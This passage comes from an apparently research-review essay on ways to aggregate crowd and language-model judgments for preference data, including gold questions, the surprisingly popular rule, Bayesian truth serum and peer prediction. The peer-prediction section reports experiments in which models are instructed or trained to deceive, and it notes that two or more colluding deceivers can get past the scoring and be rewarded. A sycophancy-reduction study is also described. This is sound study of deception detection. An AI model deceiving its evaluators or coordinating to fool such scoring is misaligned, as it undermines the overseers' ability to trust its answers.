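*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons per person. The square-root rule of thumb would give the median person about eight gold questions, but in the skin-lesion study, weighting by accuracy didn't help until people had answered about 20. If one comparison in 100 depended on a particular community's usage, the median person would see fewer than one such comparison on average.

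A small group can build much longer records of each person's judgments. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project on public space in which 18 people made 42,235 image comparisons, or about 2,350 each, on a platform that accommodated people with disabilities. That is plenty of data about each person, but 18 people are too few for methods that need a large crowd.

Developers can pay bonuses for correct answers to gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 workers, who earned a 50% bonus on top of their base pay if they got every gold question right. Half the workers got gold questions that told them which answer to choose, and the other half got real comparisons, which were better at distinguishing careful workers. But all-or-nothing bonuses are risky for insiders, who would lose the whole bonus if a single gold answer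 were wrong about their community's usage.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that payment rules are often impractical and proposes a training method that doesn't use them. The method aims to stop raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences to steer the model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this kind of protection involves a trade-off with the quality of the final model. This protection discourages people from exaggerating their preferences, but it doesn't address the problem insiders face because it doesn't give more weight to those who know more.

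### When language models are the voters

The tests closest to preference data use language models as the crowd. *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Rui Ai and colleagues, combined the answers of four models at a time on three datasets. On UltraFeedback, the models chose the better of two responses, and on MMLU they answered exam questions with four options. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that phones pregnant women and new mothers with health messages. There, the models predicted whether a woman would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds.

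The table shows what percentage of answers from the strongest model in each of four families were correct. The best single model is only a benchmark, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which model was best.

| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
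| Estimated optimal weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The team calculated the predictions from how often each pair of models agreed on other questions, instead of asking the models for them. Suppose two models are always right, two guess, and both guessers pick the wrong answer, so the vote is tied. The reliable models always agree, so each one's vote predicts the other's, which brings the predicted total for the right answer to 2.33 votes. That answer gets only two, so the rule selects the wrong one.

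Ai and colleagues prove that when every model does at least as well as chance and the models' mistakes are independent, the correct answer has a smaller advantage on average under this rule than under majority vote. Their analysis leaves out the shared bias that the rule corrects in human crowds, so the correction mostly removes support from good answers.

The inverse rule calculates how many votes would have been expected for each answer if every model had answered differently. In the example, that number is 1.67 for the right answer, so its two votes are now more than expected and the rule picks it. With two options, this amounts to adding the expected votes to the actual votes instead of subtracting them.

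That is the wrong direction for finding a hidden minority. If a developer applied the inverse rule to raters' own predictions in the 30/70 example, "yes" would score 30 + 11.6 = 41.6 and "no" would score 70 + 88.4 = 158.4.

The optimal weights extend the log-odds formula from the discussion of reputation to questions with K options. A model with accuracy x gets the weight log((K − 1) · x / (1 − x)), so on a four-option question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 3.30 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 1.95. The team estimated accuracy without an answer key in two ways. First, they looked for the accuracies that best explained how often the models agreed. Second, they treated the inverse rule's answers as correct and counted how often each model matched them. Both gave the same results for the four strong models.

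These gains over the vote are small but statistically significant. On UltraFeedback, the weights corrected 2,545 of the vote's mistakes and introduced 1,727 new ones. The team also picked out 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. The vote got 17% of these right and the weights 25%, so both methods usually failed when models shared a mistake.

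The surprisingly popular rule's results are more mixed than the theory suggests. Across 16 combinations of strong and weak models, it did worse than the vote every time on MMLU and 12 times on ARMMAN. But on UltraFeedback, the only preference dataset, it beat the vote in 15 of the 16 combinations, by an average of about 1.5 percentage points overall. This doesn't show that it found better human judgments, because an answer counts as right on UltraFeedback when it matches a label from GPT-4, another language model.

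Asking models for their predictions hasn't worked much better. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five models each question 25 times, for 125 votes per question, and also had them predict how the votes would divide. None of the five rules, including the surprisingly popular rule, consistently improved accuracy across four sets of questions. On a small set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time.

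The models predicted each other's answers better than they identified the truth. Their mistakes were too similar, and they tended to pick the same letter even when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. A crowd like this rarely contains a minority that answers correctly and also predicts that the others will answer incorrectly.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu found something similar with four models and 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and versions of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than the vote. But they gave more realistic estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, and the truth serum versions reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. A developer might therefore use such scores to decide which labels to check, even if the scores don't improve the labels.

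### Letting a model predict what people will say

A language model could instead supply only the predictions and leave the answers to people, who would then not need to answer the second question. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that models can estimate a group's overall opinion on a subjective question better than individual people can, including members of the group. They attribute this to models' low variability and other statistical properties, not to lived experience.

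However, a better prediction can make the surprisingly popular rule work less well. Suppose a model has learned how messages like this usually divide raters but can't tell whether this one contains an insult. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 30/70 example, it should predict that 9% will answer yes. The actual share is 30%, so yes wins. If the model has also learned the phrase and how few people recognise it, it will correctly predict 30%. Neither answer is then surprisingly popular, and with a small panel, the winner depends on chance.

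A developer who replaces raters' predictions with a model's therefore needs a model that can estimate the crowd's views but can't identify the correct answer, and would have to test for this on items with known answers. If the model can recognise the insult, the developer would do better to ask it what the phrase means.

### Peer prediction as a training signal

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without correct answers. Miller and colleagues' original method needed a developer who knew how one rater's answer should change the forecast of another's. Here, a language model makes that forecast:

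1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer.
3. The expert reads a second participant's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The second participant earns log(new probability / old probability).

If reading the second answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, its author earns 0.69 points. The method repeats this for every pair of participants. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, despite its name.

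In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of their size. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

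Peer prediction also detected deception by models more than 100 times as large as the expert, whereas judges that only rated answers did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its forecasts more and gets a lower score.

These results are less promising for situated expertise. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in science because participants' starting beliefs differ less there. If so, a question about one community's usage would be particularly hard for the method.

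A larger expert could also make the scores less useful. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A developer would need some items with known answers to choose a suitable expert.

The method is also vulnerable to coordination. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, it penalised a lone deceiver but rewarded deception when two or more participants deceived. A smaller expert resisted joint deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants deceived. Evaluating two models on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a direct judge evaluating one model.

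*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum to stop a model from changing its answers to please the user. It treats 64 responses from the same model as a crowd. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true", and training rewards the responses with higher truth serum scores. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

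The training used about 85 times as much computation as ordinary training on correct answers, and the ordinary training worked slightly better. Three of the other four models showed little change on the same test. The version of the truth serum with the best guarantee for small groups didn't help either, so a stronger theoretical guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a better training signal.

All 64 responses come from one model, so this method can only recover something the model already tends to say. It can't supply what a night nurse or a dialect speaker knows if the model never learned it.

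### An experiment that would test lived experience

None of the studies described so far tests these rules on questions that depend on lived experience and have checkable answers, though such a test may exist in research on disability, illness or dialect. The main tests with people used questions about state capitals, science, prices and sport.

A suitable experiment would start with a community that can document its answers. Dialect speakers could document what a phrase means with recordings or dictionary entries. Wheelchair users could try to enter a building and record whether they managed it without help, before raters judge the entrance from a photograph. Two teams from the community would work separately, and the researchers would drop any item on which the teams disagreed. No one from either team would later be a rater.

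The researchers might use 100 items that a pilot suggests most outsiders get wrong, and 100 ordinary ones. They would recruit 30 people with the relevant experience and 70 without it, but they wouldn't give the rules that information. Each person would give an answer, a probability, and predictions of the crowd's answers and average probability. If each response took three times as long as a plain answer and cost three times as much, the total cost would be $18,000, and each person would work for about nine and a half hours over several sessions.

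The researchers could then apply every combining rule to the same data. They could draw smaller panels of 3, 5 or 20 people from the 100, and vary the share with relevant experience. To set reputation weights, they could use half the items as gold questions and apply the resulting weights to the other half. They should compare gold answers written by the community with gold answers from outsiders, because the source of the gold answers could matter more than the choice of formula. They should also include a simple benchmark that uses only the answers of people who said beforehand that they had the relevant experience.

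How people are paid can change what they report, so the researchers would have to test each payment method on a separate crowd, assigned at random. One crowd would receive flat pay, another would be paid according to the truth serum, and a third according to a peer-prediction rule. With the same number of people and items in each crowd, the base cost would be $54,000.

The experiment also needs a minority that gives wrong answers. On another 100 items with a documented answer of no, the researchers would instruct 30 outsiders to answer yes, with the same confidence and predictions that the real insiders typically gave. In a second version, the researchers would instead tell the 30 a false story about what the phrase means, so that they answer sincerely, like the raters who believed the rumour in the earlier example. The researchers would correct the story afterwards.

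For each rule, the researchers would count how many of the insiders' correct answers it recovered, how many of the false minority's answers it accepted, and how many correct majority answers it overturned. A rule that recovered 80% of the insiders' answers but also accepted 80% of the false ones would only be favouring minorities. The surprisingly popular rule should have this problem, as it did with the rumour. Records might separate the insiders from the false minority, unless the false minority answered carefully on everything else.

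Finally, new raters could read one explanation from each side before answering. This would test Fazelpour and Fleisher's claim that disagreement becomes productive when people give reasons. It would also show whether an explanation helps outsiders accept a minority answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

With 100 obscure items, a recovery rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could miss small differences between rules. The researchers would also need to repeat it with other communities, since people who speak a dialect may predict outsiders' mistakes better or worse than people who use a wheelchair. It would make sense to check the labels before training any reward models on them because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, the finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's work.
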